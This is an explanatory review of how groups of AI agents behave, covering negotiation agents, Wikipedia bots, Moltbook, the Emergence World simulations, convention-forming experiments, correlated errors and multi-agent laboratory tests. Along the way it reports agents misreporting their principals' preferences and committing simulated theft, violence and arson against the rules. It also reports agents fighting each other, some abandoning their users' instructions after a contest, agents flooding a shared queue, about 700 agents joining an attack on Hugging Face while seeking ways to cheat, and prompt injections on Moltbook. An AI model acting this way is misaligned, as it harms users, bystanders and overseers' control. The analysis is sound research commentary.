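Early experiments by Zhu and colleagues found that more capable agents negotiate better deals, a result that both Tomašev and colleagues and Hadfield and Koh cite. Wealthy people could buy better agents, use them to become wealthier, and then buy even better ones.

Tomašev and colleagues draw on an idea from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Every user would receive the same amount of agent currency to bid for shared resources such as computing power. If two people wanted the same holiday accommodation, one person's agent could give way in return for currency, then spend it on something that mattered more to its user. A successful auction would pass Dworkin's "envy test", meaning that nobody would prefer another person's purchases and leftover currency to their own. They admit that better agents might still bid more cleverly, and that people without agents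 would need some other form of representation. To keep budgets equal, the scheme would also have to stop rich users from buying extra currency with ordinary money, which requires firmly separating the agent economy from the ordinary one.

An agent may also misreport what its principal wants, sometimes to the principal's advantage. In the noise example, an agent might claim that its resident loses only 50 cents, hoping for a smaller bill. If the average claim fell below $2.05, the deal would fail even though everyone stood to gain. Hadfield and Koh describe a related danger in bargaining, where people often do better by sending a negotiator who is less eager to agree than they are. AI makes such negotiators easy to create, and if both sides use them, a worthwhile deal may collapse. *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare* (Madmon and Tennenholtz, 2026) proposes intervening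 earlier, by mediating people's choice of models, instructions and tools for their agents.

Agents can also do harm through honest mistakes. Hadfield and Koh cite a model by Liang in which AI "clones" of people search an unlimited population for good matches on their behalf. When a match depends on enough traits, even small errors in the clones make people worse off than if they had met just two candidates in person. Shopping agents' mistakes are less worrying for prices, because independent and unbiased errors cancel out in a large market, but this doesn't happen if many agents favour the same seller. MIT IDE's *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets* points out that users can't see whether an agent has an incentive to promote sponsored products.

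As a safeguard, agents could ask their principals about important choices, as Tomašev and colleagues suggest for high bids. But asking takes up people's time. If that time is worth $15 an hour, one minute of each resident's time adds 25 cents to the cost of the noise deal, which is still worth making. Four minutes would add $1 and use up the entire gain.

### Who writes the rules

Much of this work comes from researchers at Google, which develops agents and a protocol for communication between them. Entry rules that protect users can also protect established companies from competitors. *Distributional AGI Safety* lists capture of the infrastructure as a risk and proposes measures against monopolies. Evans and colleagues would divide power so that no human or artificial body regulates itself.

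Both answers need governments able and willing to enforce them. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, governments may lose their reasons to do so as they depend less on people. Supporters can reply that people should therefore build the institutions now, while voters, workers and customers still have influence.

Competition makes even that harder. If safety checks make an agent slower and more expensive, careless rivals may drive it out of the market. Tomašev and colleagues hope that certified agents could charge higher prices. Customers may well pay more for an agent that is less likely to lose their money, but they have less reason to pay for protection that mainly benefits strangers. Certification would probably have to be compulsory to prevent harms that mainly affect strangers.

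## The view that much reported group behaviour is misread

Both previous views assume that groups of agents do things their members would not do alone. Sceptics accept that this can happen, as it did with the two booksellers' programs, but think many of the best-known reports have other explanations. People may have written or prompted the behaviour. Agents may show *correlated behaviour*, meaning they act alike because they share a model, instructions or signals, and would have done the same without interacting. Or researchers may have mistaken routine work for conflict. Wikipedia's bots, the social network Moltbook and the simulated towns of Emergence World all made headlines, and part of the original claim still holds in each case.

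### Wikipedia's editing bots

Wikipedia's volunteers run bots, programs that fix links, undo vandalism and do other repetitive work. Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2016), in *Even Good Bots Fight*, identified 1,549 bots and studied how often they reverted one another in 13 language editions between 2001 and 2010. A revert restores an earlier version of a page, undoing another editor's change. The team found reverts by computing a digital fingerprint of each version's text and looking for versions whose fingerprint matched an earlier one.

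Over the ten years, bots on the English edition reverted other bots an average of 105 times each, while human editors reverted other people 3 times. But bots also make far more edits, and only about 0.2% of their edits were reverts of other bots, compared with 7.9% for humans. Tsvetkova and colleagues therefore did not claim that bots fought more than people. They were struck by how often the reverts were mutual. In 46% of the English bot pairs with any reverts, each bot had reverted the other at least once, compared with 9% of human pairs, and some exchanges lasted for years. They concluded that bots designed to collaborate "may end up in continuous disagreement", probably because volunteers built them separately with no formal way to coordinate.

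This surprised Geiger and Halfaker, who had each edited Wikipedia for more than ten years. For *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (2017), they collected 561,936 reverts between bots in the articles of seven editions up to the end of 2016. Half of the reverts came more than 62 days after the edit they undid. In 93.9% of cases the reverted bot never reverted back on the same article. They then read the histories of individual cases, wrote more than 60 patterns to recognise types of work from bots' edit summaries, and checked random samples by hand.

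The press had reported one case as a fight between Xqbot and DarknessBot. An editor renamed the article on relations between Japan and the United States, putting spaces around the dash in the title. An older page that redirected readers to the article now sent them through a second redirect, so Xqbot pointed it straight at the new title. Seven months later another editor removed the spaces, and DarknessBot pointed the page back. Under the fingerprint method this counts as a revert, but both bots were running the same code to do the same job, and any disagreement was between the two editors over the spacing in the title.

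Maintaining such forwarding pages and the links between language editions accounted for 95.8% of the reverts. Geiger and Halfaker estimated that genuine conflict accounted for no more than 4%. When they counted only repeated reverts within 180 days that matched no known type of routine work, the figure was about 0.5%.

The 46% and 93.9% figures are compatible because they count different things. Tsvetkova and colleagues counted a pair as reciprocal if each bot had reverted the other anywhere in the encyclopedia, whereas Geiger and Halfaker looked at one article at a time. Two bots that maintain links on thousands of pages will eventually each revert the other, even if they never do so on the same page.

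Some real conflicts between bots remain. Mathbot and FrescoBot wrote a link in different ways and reverted each other 41 times between April 2010 and October 2012. In July 2016, a bug made CyberBot II delete parts of references that AnomieBOT then restored, and the two exchanged 396 reverts on 15 pages. The bug also shows that sorting reverts by their summaries can be unreliable, because CyberBot II's summaries still described its deletions as rescues.

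Volunteers had already found and settled every real fight that Geiger and Halfaker examined, although the one involving Mathbot took them more than two years. Wikipedia also has a committee that approves each bot for a specific task, and administrators can block a bot that misbehaves. This is modest support for the view that institutions can keep agents in order, at least when the agents have narrow tasks and known owners. Halfaker worked for the foundation that runs Wikipedia, but he and Geiger published their code and data. Tsvetkova and colleagues already believed the conflict had ended in 2013, when a central database took over the links between editions. They were right that simple bots can get into loops nobody intended, but the evidence that such loops were common does not hold up.

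### Moltbook

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 as a discussion site where only AI agents were supposed to post. *When AI Agents Teach Each Other* (2026) reports that it had 2.45 million registered agents, 775,620 posts and 12.1 million comments in February. Far fewer agents were active. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, collected 226,938 posts and a sample of the comments up to 10 February, and found that they came from 55,932 accounts.

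Within days, agents on Moltbook seemed to have claimed consciousness, founded a religion called Crustafarianism, written manifestos against humanity and started developing a private language. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity". The security company Wiz then found that anyone could access the site's database. About 17,000 human accounts ran the 1.5 million agents that Moltbook claimed at the time, and anyone with an agent's key could post as that agent.

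Li tried to use the timing of posts to distinguish human influence from autonomous activity. OpenClaw, the software that runs the agents, wakes each one on a schedule, typically every four hours or more, to read the site and decide whether to post. An agent left alone should therefore post at fairly even intervals, and a person who prompts it will make them less even. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts by their mean. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give about 0.2, while gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours have the same mean but give more than 1. Among the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5, which Li classed as autonomous, and 54.8% scored above 1, which Li classed as human-influenced.

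Li also traced six themes that had made headlines, and none began with a clearly regular account. The first posts about consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency came from irregular ones. Many agents called their owners "my human", a phrase that originated in Moltbook's own instruction file, which suggested that agents "share something you helped your human with today". Posts hostile to humanity fell from 0.43% of the total to 0.06% after an outage that forced owners to log their agents in again. Li takes this as a sign that people had been keeping the theme going, though the same drop would be seen if the theme was already fading.

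The timing test is indirect. An agent may post irregularly because it finds little worth answering or because its owner's computer is off, and a person can schedule prompts at even intervals. Li had no accounts whose true status was known, and neither the content of the posts nor the owners' profiles matched the timing results. The main check is therefore the outage. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after it, 87.7% had irregular timing, which is consistent with people having to step in. But Li also writes that regular agents resumed before human operators did, which contradicts this. *When AI Agents Teach Each Other* estimates from posting patterns and owners' disclosures that only 15–20% of active posters had some human steering. The two estimates differ too much to establish how much of the activity on Moltbook came from people.

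Regular posting doesn't show that an agent is independent either. *When Agents Talk* (2026) points out that owners write the files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and topics, so the agent works "more like a programmable persona than an independent actor". Even without prompting, an agent may preach Crustafarianism because its owner wrote that instruction into its file.

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, tested whether Moltbook's agents changed one another. They divided each agent's posts into batches of ten and checked whether each batch moved closer in meaning to the best-received posts of the previous batch and away from the worst-received, using randomly shuffled scores as a baseline. They also checked whether the 20 posts an agent wrote after commenting on a post were more like that post than the 20 it wrote before, using a random post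 from the same day as a baseline. Neither the scores their posts received nor commenting on a post visibly changed what agents wrote.

These are good comparisons, but they measure only topic and wording. An agent could follow a harmful instruction in a post and go on writing about the same things as before. Li and colleagues also assume that no people took part, which Wiz's discovery makes hard to believe.

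Other signs point to shallow contact. According to *The Moltbook Illusion*, when one agent commented on another's post, the other reciprocated about 1% of the time, compared with 20–30% in typical human networks. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) says the agents may be thinly imitating how people behave online, or may have a form of social life that looks unlike ours. It is hard to tell which without a human comparison. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) describes its lack of a human comparison as its most important gap, and acknowledges that it did not verify that the accounts were non-human.

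So Moltbook is weak evidence that agents form societies. It is still good evidence that very large numbers of agents can read and answer one another in public while almost nobody can tell who is responsible for what.

### Emergence World

The company Emergence AI avoided the problem of hidden human users by building its own world. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) put ten agents in a simulated town with more than 40 locations for 15 days. The agents had roles such as engineer or conflict mediator, kept diaries, and could pass proposals at a town hall with 70% of the vote. An agent that ran out of energy died. The rules forbade theft, violence and arson, but the agents had working tools for all three. The researchers ran five such towns, which differed only in the language model behind the agents.

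| Model in the town | Recorded crimes | Agents alive at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 (all dead within four days) |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 (all dead within a week) |
| All four mixed | 352 | 3 |

The crime totals are the team's own, as reported by IFLScience, and cover only successful punches, thefts and arson. Akkil and colleagues conclude that how an agent behaves depends partly on the agents around it, so testing a model alone is not enough. Their best evidence is the mixed town, where Claude agents committed some violent crimes, though they had committed none when they lived only with each other.

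The crime totals are easy to misread. Grok's agents committed 183 crimes in about four days and Gemini's committed 683 in fifteen, so both groups averaged roughly 46 a day. Yet OECD's *Grok AI Causes Total Societal Collapse in Simulation* (2026), an AI-generated summary in a database of AI incidents, states that Claude and Gemini "maintained order". GPT-5-mini's near-perfect record is little evidence of good behaviour because, as Gizmodo noted, its agents were soon all dead.

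Akkil and colleagues' interpretation is open to a similar objection. Crime in the mixed town rose quickly and then levelled off, and they suggest that the behaviour had reached saturation or that the population had begun to restrain itself. But the team also told reporters that the total levelled off when seven of the ten agents died, which left the survivors with fewer agents to rob.

Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times and report the same general outcome each time, but they give figures from only one "representative" run per town. The ten agents in a town share a history, since one act of arson can set off days of revenge, so a town counts as one observation, not ten. If the general outcomes did repeat, chance probably doesn't explain the gap between no crimes and several hundred, but it could easily explain the gap between 352 and 683. There is even less evidence for the change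 in Claude's behaviour, because the mixed town's ten agents were split among four models and only a few can have been Claude.

The company also invented the town's physics and economy. A model that meets a button for punching people may treat the whole thing as a game, as many human players would, and behave quite differently with a real payment account. None of the four models was its developer's strongest at the time, and the paper warns that the study was not designed to rank models. (Whether any simulation can forecast a real population is a further question, which a later section takes up.)

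Fortune (2026) describes Emergence AI as a start-up that sells AI to businesses, and such a company benefits if people believe long-running agents need special testing. However, Emergence AI released the prompts, logs and settings, so outsiders can rerun the towns. So far, the runs support the claim that different models can behave very differently under the same rules, but they are only weak evidence that the agents changed one another.

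### How to tell interaction from its imitations

Suppose ten agents in a simulated town all start greeting one another with the same odd phrase. Researchers would need to rule out several other explanations before concluding that a custom had spread.

The simplest check is to run a control group of, say, ten agents separately, with the same model, instructions and tools. If eight of them produce the same phrase alone and nine produce it in a group, contact explains very little. Emergence World could have used this check for arson, since a lone agent can still burn down a building. Theft requires someone to steal from, so the control for it would need neighbours that follow a fixed script.

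An agent may also start using the phrase simply because it is in a conversation, no matter who the partner is. Researchers can test this by shuffling partners, so that each agent still receives messages, but from a different run in which nobody used the phrase. If the phrase appears just as often, the agents did not pick it up from one another. On a live site, researchers can only compare after the fact, and the nearest equivalent is the random posts and shuffled scores that Li and colleagues used on Moltbook.

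Repeated runs show whether an outcome was a fluke, provided that the researchers report all of them. Even the same outcome in five runs out of five is weaker evidence than it seems, because an outcome with a 55% chance of happening in each independent run would occur in all five about 5% of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05).

Researchers need to vary agents' prompts because an agent that seems to take the initiative may be following instructions. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) varies the instruction files of agents on Moltbook. One version tells an agent to post freely, start conversations and not wait for human input, while another tells it to keep no memory between sessions. If a supposed group behaviour disappears when a sentence in the prompt changes, that sentence was a large part of the cause.

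Checking for human authorship is hardest on public sites. Timing and sudden changes in an account's style give clues, but Li suggests the more direct approach of running experiments in which the researchers know which agents a person has prompted. Such experiments would at least show how often the timing test is wrong.

None of the five checks would have revealed the mistake about Wikipedia. Its bots did repeatedly undo one another's edits without a person typing each one, but it was wrong to call this a fight. Geiger and Halfaker found the mistake by reading the cases and learning what the edits were for. Researchers can apply most of the five checks more easily in laboratory experiments on groups of agents, which the next section covers, than on a live site.

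### Imitated behaviour can still do harm

Language models learned from human writing, which is full of cults, threats and revolutions, so a sceptic can fairly say that an agent that writes a manifesto is reproducing a familiar genre. But an agent with tools can also act on what it writes, and if it steals a password while playing a part, the theft is still real.

Much of the sceptics' own evidence supports this reply. *When Agents Talk* argues that harmful activity on Moltbook does not necessarily reflect the agents' intentions, and adds that a poorly protected model will carry out an owner's harmful instructions at scale. Four accounts, probably under common control, wrote 131,399 comments on Moltbook, nearly all of them in one day. Li cites a separate analysis that found prompt injections (text intended to make any agent that reads it obey the writer) in 2.6% of the site's content. Li also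 reports that a cryptocurrency rose by 1,800% as people spent real money on the idea that the machines had become sentient.

Correlated behaviour can be as harmful as coordinated behaviour. If thousands of agents share a model and make the same mistake in the same hour, the damage is the same whether or not they communicated.

The sceptics' distinction still matters because the remedy depends on the cause. If an owner's instructions cause the harm, the remedy is to find the owner or block the account. If a shared model causes it, separating the agents achieves nothing, but using a wider range of models might help. Changing how agents are connected makes sense only if they trigger one another's behaviour. On Moltbook, the four accounts' share of comments fell from about 32% to 0.5% after the platform intervened, which suggests the cause was an ordinary spammer, though other high-volume accounts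 soon took over some of their activity.

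## Do groups of agents behave in ways that tests of single agents miss?

Laboratory experiments have found clear differences between how groups of agents behave and how their individual members behave. Some arise because agents influence one another. Others arise because the agents' behaviour is correlated, which testing a single copy of a model would not reveal.

### How a shared name arises

A convention is a shared choice that each member of a group keeps to because the others do, such as driving on the left. The naming game is a standard model of how conventions form with nobody in charge. In each round, two agents are chosen at random, one as the speaker and one as the hearer. The speaker sends a word from its list, or invents one if the list is empty. If the word is new to the hearer, the hearer adds it to its list. If the hearer already has the word, both agents delete all their other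 words.

Suppose agent 1 invents "bix" and sends it to agent 2. Agent 3 then invents "dov" and sends it to agent 2, which now has both words. When agent 2 speaks to agent 1, it happens to send "bix". Agent 1 already has that word, so agent 2 deletes "dov". Agent 2 then sends "bix" to agent 3, which adds it. When agent 1 also sends "bix" to agent 3, agent 3 deletes "dov". All three now use "bix", though they could just as easily have settled on "dov".

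Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, replaced these simple rules with language models. In each round, two agents drawn at random from a group of 24 each picked one of ten letters without seeing the other's choice. If the letters matched, both gained 100 points; otherwise, both lost 50. Each agent's prompt contained its last five rounds and an instruction to maximise its own points. The prompt described a two-player game and never mentioned a group, and agents earned no points for agreement among all 24.

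Groups of all four models still settled on a single letter. Three of the models did so by about the fifteenth round, while Llama 2, the least advanced, took longer. Llama 3 agents also reached agreement in groups of 200, and when they could choose from the whole alphabet.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that the agreement was spontaneous. They object that the simulation's code narrows an agent's options to the word that last matched, which makes another match more likely. They also described the game to 14 models and asked whether it resembled any known theory. Most recognised it as a coordination game, and many predicted that the players would converge. The agents may therefore have been repeating what their training data contained about such games.

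Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answer that every model they asked took the game to have only two players. The textbook advice for two players is to stick with the first letter that matches. Different pairs match on different letters, so agents that followed this advice rigidly would never have reached agreement across the group. The reply is less convincing on whether agreement is surprising, since the rules rewarded matching. It is stronger on which letter wins and how easily a few agents can replace it, because a model couldn't predict either from knowing only that such games converge.

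### Biased groups with unbiased members

To see why some letters won more often than others, Flint Ashery and colleagues reduced the choice to Q and M. They asked Llama 3.1 to choose 10,000 times with no memory of earlier rounds, and it picked M 5,079 times, which is consistent with a fair coin. But groups of Llama 3.1 agents settled on M in all 40 runs.

This happens because of how agents react to their first few rounds. Agents almost always repeated a letter that matched and switched after one that didn't. After two failures, however, Llama 3.1 treated the two letters differently. An agent that had played M and then Q without a match chose M next 84.8% of the time, while an agent that had played Q and then M without a match chose Q only 45.1% of the time. Averaged over the likely histories, the chance of choosing M was 56.3% by an agent's third interaction. Agents then met M more often,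 so M produced more matches, and this continued until Q disappeared.

"Unbiased" therefore describes only an agent with an empty memory here. A more thorough test of one agent would have exposed the bias. To study larger groups, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, recorded how likely a model was to choose each word after every possible history, then simulated groups from those probabilities. The results closely matched those from groups in which the model itself made every choice.

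This shortcut works only when there are few words. With two words, each round has four possible outcomes (two choices for the agent and two for its partner), so a full five-round memory has 4⁵ = 1,024 possible contents. With ten words, each round has 100 possible outcomes, and there are ten billion possible memories.

Flint and colleagues tested four models on 11 word pairs and found that putting agents in groups could strengthen, create or reverse a preference. A lone Llama 3.1 agent leaned towards "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more leaned towards "gay". Lone agents from all four models had almost the same preferences between "her" and "his", but groups of Qwen and Phi agents favoured "her", while groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents favoured "his".

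Larger groups were also more predictable. For one word pair, the share of GPT-4o groups that settled on the favoured word rose from 63% to 72%, 98% and 100% as the groups grew. Early luck can decide the outcome in a small group, but it averages out in a large one, where a slight asymmetry in how agents respond is enough to determine the result. A company that tested a handful of agents might therefore see varied outcomes, then find that the full-sized group always made the same choice.

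### How a few agents overturn a convention

Flint Ashery and colleagues also started with groups that fully agreed on one letter and introduced committed agents, which always used the other letter. They looked for the smallest number of committed agents that would make all the other agents switch.

| Model | Runs that settled on M / on Q | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
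|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 40 / 0 | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Llama 3.1 | 40 / 0 | 10 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 / 14 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
| Llama 2 | 36 / 4 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

In similar experiments with people, a committed minority of about 25% was enough. The share needed varied much more between models. One committed agent in 48 could overturn Q among Llama 3 agents, and Llama 3.1 agents abandoned Q without any committed agents. Llama 2 agents gave up M only when two thirds of the group opposed it.

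The evidence of group bias is weak for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 about 8% of the time, and overturning either letter took the same number of committed agents.

The experiments show that a small group can overturn a convention, but the percentages probably won't carry over to agents doing real work. Each threshold comes from three to ten runs, every group consisted of copies of one model, and all four models were old by late 2026. An agent in these experiments also loses nothing by giving up a letter once its partners have changed, whereas a convention about file formats or payment terms may have other software built around it.

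### Following the majority

In the naming game, an agent meets one partner at a time. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2026), De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia instead showed each agent what all the others had chosen. Half the agents started with one meaningless label and half with another. The researchers then repeatedly picked an agent at random, showed it a list of the others' current labels and had it choose again. The agents had no memory, no reward and no instruction to agree.

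For nine of the ten models, the probability that an agent chose label A roughly followed one formula:

P(A) = ½[1 + tanh(βm)]

Here m is A's lead as a fraction of the group, so a 60–40 split gives 0.2. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1, and β measures how strongly the model follows the majority. If β is 3, an agent that sees a 60–40 split chooses A about 77% of the time, so the lead tends to grow. If β is 0.5, it chooses A about 55% of the time, so the lead tends to shrink. The change from shrinking to growing happens at β = 1. Physicists use the same formula to describe how the atoms in a magnet line up.

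Complete agreement requires a larger β. Even when everyone else has chosen A, an agent picks the other label with probability roughly e^(−2β). If each of N agents chooses once, about N × e^(−2β) will dissent, which is below 1 only if β exceeds ½ ln N. That threshold is about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

For most models, β also fell as groups grew, which limited how large a group could reach agreement. De Marzo and colleagues estimated the limit at about 30 agents for Llama 3, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. They found no limit for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in groups of up to 1,000, the largest they tried. More capable models generally had higher limits.

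The paper compares these limits with the 150 to 300 members of informal human groups. The comparison is loose because people in such groups have to maintain relationships, while the agents only read a list. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) quotes De Marzo as saying that "a basic ingredient is in place", but that the results don't show agents can already cooperate on complex tasks.

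Following the majority is useful when any choice will do, but it can also hold a group in a position that its members would not otherwise favour. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, replaced the meaningless labels with 100 pairs of opposing positions, most of them political, and ran nine models. The formula then needs a second number, h, for the model's own preference:

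P(A) = ½[1 + tanh(β(m + h))]

A preference of 0.2 has the same pull as a 60–40 majority. A group can get stuck on the side its model disfavours if the preference is weak enough compared with conformity. This can happen with preferences below about 0.27 when β is 2, and up to about 0.43 when β is 3.

Groups of 50 agents running Google's Gemma 3 always moved towards "gender self-identification" rather than "biological sex classification" when they started evenly split. When 90% of the agents started with "biological sex classification", nearly all the groups stayed there. However, groups running the same model always returned to renewable energy when the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels. De Marzo and colleagues calculated that groups could get stuck in this way on more than 60% of the pairs of options with Gemma 3, about 60% with a small Gemini model and about 30% with GPT-5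 mini.

A temporary influence could therefore have a lasting effect. In one test, 35 agents that never changed their opinion joined the 50 ordinary ones. After they left, the ordinary agents kept the opinion they had adopted. No ordinary agent remembered the ones that had left, but each still saw a list on which most of the others held the new opinion. For some pairs, fewer than one stubborn agent for every ten ordinary ones was enough to change the group's opinion.

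The paper calls this "collective misalignment", which sounds worse than what happened. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) points out that an agent counts as aligned here if it follows its own default position. A group that ends up on the other side of a political dispute has not necessarily done anything harmful. The agents also saw only a list of opinions, without facts or arguments, and the researchers had switched off or minimised step-by-step reasoning in the models that offered it. Agents with reasons to weigh might follow the crowd less.

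### Many copies, one mistake

Agents can also fail together without influencing one another at all. Suppose a company runs 100 agents, and each makes a serious error on 5% of days. The average is five errors a day, whether or not the agents tend to err on the same days. But the variance, which measures how much the daily number fluctuates, is

np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

where n is the number of agents, p is each agent's chance of an error and ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two agents. If the agents are independent, ρ is 0 and the variance is 100 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 4.75. The standard deviation is the square root of this, about 2.2 errors. If ρ is 0.5, the term in square brackets is 50.5, the variance is about 240 and the standard deviation is 15.5.

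One way to get a correlation of 0.5 is for all the agents to succeed or fail together on half the days and to err independently on the rest. All 100 would then fail at once on 2.5% of days, or about nine days a year. If the agents were always independent, 20 or more would err on the same day only about once in ten million days.

On most days, though, the correlated agents would look better. They would make no errors on 48% of days, compared with 0.6% for independent agents. Somebody who watched them for a week would have an 84% chance of never seeing them all fail.

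Correlated mistakes also make a second reviewer less useful. If two reviewers each miss 5% of faults and their mistakes are independent, both will miss 0.25% of faults. If the correlation between their mistakes is 0.5, both will miss 2.6%, about ten times as many.

A test that reports only an average error rate would give 5% in all these cases. To estimate the correlation, researchers have to give many copies of the agent the same problem and see how often they fail together.

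The figure of 0.5 is only an illustration, but agents that share a model can behave very similarly. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments in which groups of Claude agents worked on shared tasks. In one, 30 agents started building a computer game at the same time, and 18 named their branch (a separate line of work on the code) "mvp-game-loop". In another, agents could write short fiction about anything they liked, and several agents in different runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

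The company selected these striking examples, and they involve names rather than errors. The agents also shared a developer and had nearly the same instructions. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more because they will have different histories and come from different companies. It still expects agents facing the same situation to act more alike than people would.

Agents that behave similarly do more damage when they share a limited resource. Anthropic asked agents to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and gave them no way to coordinate. The agents set up programs that requested a place in the queue about 30 times a second. A system with no other users might easily handle one such program's 108,000 requests an hour. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. Anthropic does not say whether other runs were as bad. It suggests that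 a shared forum could help agents agree on limits, depending on their instructions and how readily the model cooperates.

### Facts that stay with one agent

Groups can also fail because their members don't share what they know. Suppose four agents must choose between two job candidates, Ana and Ben. All four know the same two facts in Ana's favour, and each also knows one fact in Ben's favour that the others don't. Ana looks better to each agent, by two facts to one, but if they pooled what they know, Ben would look better, by four to two. Psychologists call this a hidden profile.

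Anthropic had groups of four Claude agents discuss and then vote on decisions of this kind about hiring, investments and property. Groups running Mythos 5, the strongest model in the test, chose the better option about 85% of the time. Groups running the other models did so 17–36% of the time, worse than tossing a coin, because the facts they all shared favoured the worse option. Each model ran 400 times, so chance doesn't explain the gap. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

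This is the clearest case in Anthropic's experiments of a group doing worse than a test of one agent would suggest. The single agent had an easier job, though, because it didn't need to find out what others knew or persuade them that it mattered. People fail at this task too, usually because they discuss what everyone already knows. The Mythos 5 result suggests the problem may shrink as models improve, but the experiment tested only one model family.

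Making agents trust each other more would not fully solve the problem. In another experiment, Anthropic had an agent choose routes using reports from four scripted informants, one of which sometimes lied. The agent could catch the liar by comparing reports, but nobody warned it that a source might be unreliable. As the liar lied more often, the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to about 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. An agent needs to be wary enough not to follow a liar but still listen to a colleague who knows something important. Anthropic notes that people use reputations, courts and peer review to help decide whom to believe, and agents have few equivalents.

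### Conflict and organisation

A test of one agent also can't show what it will do when another agent is undoing its work. Anthropic told three copies of the same model to each convert the same program into a different programming language. At first, no agent knew the others existed. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times per model, for four hours each time, and sorted the endings into force, passivity (all but one agent gave up), truce and no settlement.

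With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. But greater ability didn't always keep agents from using force. In some runs with Mythos models, one agent won by force before the agents reversed this and agreed on a truce.

A truce between agents may not be what their users wanted. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to see which language performed best, and the losers abandoned their users' instructions. The contest may have been a sensible way to end a pointless dispute, but the decision belonged to the users who had given the conflicting orders. In many other truces, the agents asked for a person to step in. Anthropic says a real deployment inspired the experiment, but it designed the conflict deliberately, so the results don't indicate how often agents receive incompatible orders.

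Groups may also behave less ethically than their members. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* describes a study that compared single agents with organisations of agents, all built from models trained to follow the written principles Anthropic uses for Claude. The organisations met business goals more effectively but did worse on ethical criteria. The paper adds that neither this study nor the others it reviews established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned beforehand. The groups might therefore have exposed faults that their members already had.

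The same uncertainty applies to an incident outside the laboratory in July 2026. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work independently on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*, about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board, where one agent assigned jobs to the rest. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson thinks the group made its members behave worse, but notes that most agents probably found the board only because they were already looking for ways to cheat.

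### What groups can do better

Groups of agents can also achieve more than agents working separately. Anthropic gave 45 agents running Mythos Preview a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which were new and valid. For comparison, Anthropic ran independent agents and assigned each a different part of the code.

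The group found 266 flaws while producing 27 million tokens (the small units of text that language models process), or about 9.9 flaws per million tokens. The independent agents found 21 flaws with 6.5 million tokens, or about 3.2 per million. But the independent agents could search only each project's core code, and about half of the flaws the group found were elsewhere. Within the core code, Anthropic judged the two methods roughly equally effective for the computing they used.

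The two methods found only 12 of the same flaws. Anthropic calls the methods largely complementary, but the group found 254 flaws that the independent agents missed, and the independent agents found only 9 that the group missed. Much of the group's advantage may have come from its freedom to choose where to search, which Anthropic could also have given the independent agents. A fairer test of cooperation would give 45 agents the same freedom but no forum. There is some sign that the forum mattered, since agents in the group built tools and came to specialise in particular kinds of flaw.

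Searching for flaws is also unusually easy to divide among agents, because when one agent misses a flaw, the others' work is unaffected. Building a program together is harder. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours making a text-based fantasy game. All the games were bad, and it made little difference whether the prompt assigned roles, appointed a chief executive or left the agents to organise themselves.

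But the models coordinated in very different ways. In groups of 80, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents proposed 876 and 980 changes to the code, but few of these reached the finished program, often because they conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents mostly avoided conflicts by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents regularly worked on the same files and still got most of their changes accepted.

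Developers rarely publish tests of this kind. As of August 2026, Anderson knew of only two examples in system cards, the reports developers release with new models. These were a set of basic group tests for Claude Opus 5 and a simulated business competition.

Developers could test for some group behaviour without running a group. They could give many copies of an agent the same task to see how similar their mistakes are, or show one agent an invented majority opinion to measure how readily it conforms. But the flooded queue and the fight over programming languages developed only because agents were changing something that others were using. To find problems like these, developers would have to run the agents together, in close to the numbers they intend to use.

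## Do agents in markets collude or destabilise prices?

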